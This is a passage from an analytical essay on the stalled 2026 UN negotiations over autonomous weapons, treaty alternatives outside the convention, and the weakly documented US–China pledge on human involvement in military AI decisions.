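The convention's members met for a review conference from 16 to 21 November 2026, where they could have opened treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites the campaigners' count of 98 states that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block any proposal. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer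 robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding measures.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text changed over the last days. He writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the outcome agrees with the news agencies'. By Thursday evening someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, but the instrument no longer had to be a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to three of these terms, and by 3:30 a.m. the draft no longer contained them.

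The remaining mandate is for states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

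The ambassador has a point, because a group told to write an agreement is further along than one told to discuss its elements. But the same countries will still have a veto in 2028. In 2017, Russell estimated that a ban within ten years was less likely than not. That now looks too optimistic, because the group won't finish its text by 2027.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention, as Løvold recommends. Campaigners against landmines did this in the 1990s, when the convention's members would not agree to ban landmines, and produced a treaty without the United States, Russia or China. That treaty made landmines disreputable and led many countries to destroy their stocks. But by 2025 several members intended to withdraw, mostly countries that feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same problem from the start. What Russell most admires in the ban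 on chemical weapons is its checks on the industry that makes the ingredients. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way would lack such checks in several of the countries where most of the industry is.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

An understanding between the two largest military powers might achieve more than a treaty without them. After President Trump and President Xi met in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported this in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, but noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement.

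The evidence for the promise is therefore one official's description of a conversation. The promise also seems at odds with the American vote, in December 2025, against a General Assembly resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. A government can reject a UN text and still want the same thing, and the United States objected to the related resolution more because of global governance than because of human control. But neither side has written the promise down, so each would find it hard to hold the other to it.

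Even a written version would depend on what "involved" means. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name from Lavender was involved in the decision. So is a commander who releases 50,000 drones with a description of the people to kill, since somebody has to give the order. To rule out the film's attack, the two governments would have to agree that a person decides on each target. They would also have to find a way to check this inside the weapons, which look the same from the outside whether or not a person decides.
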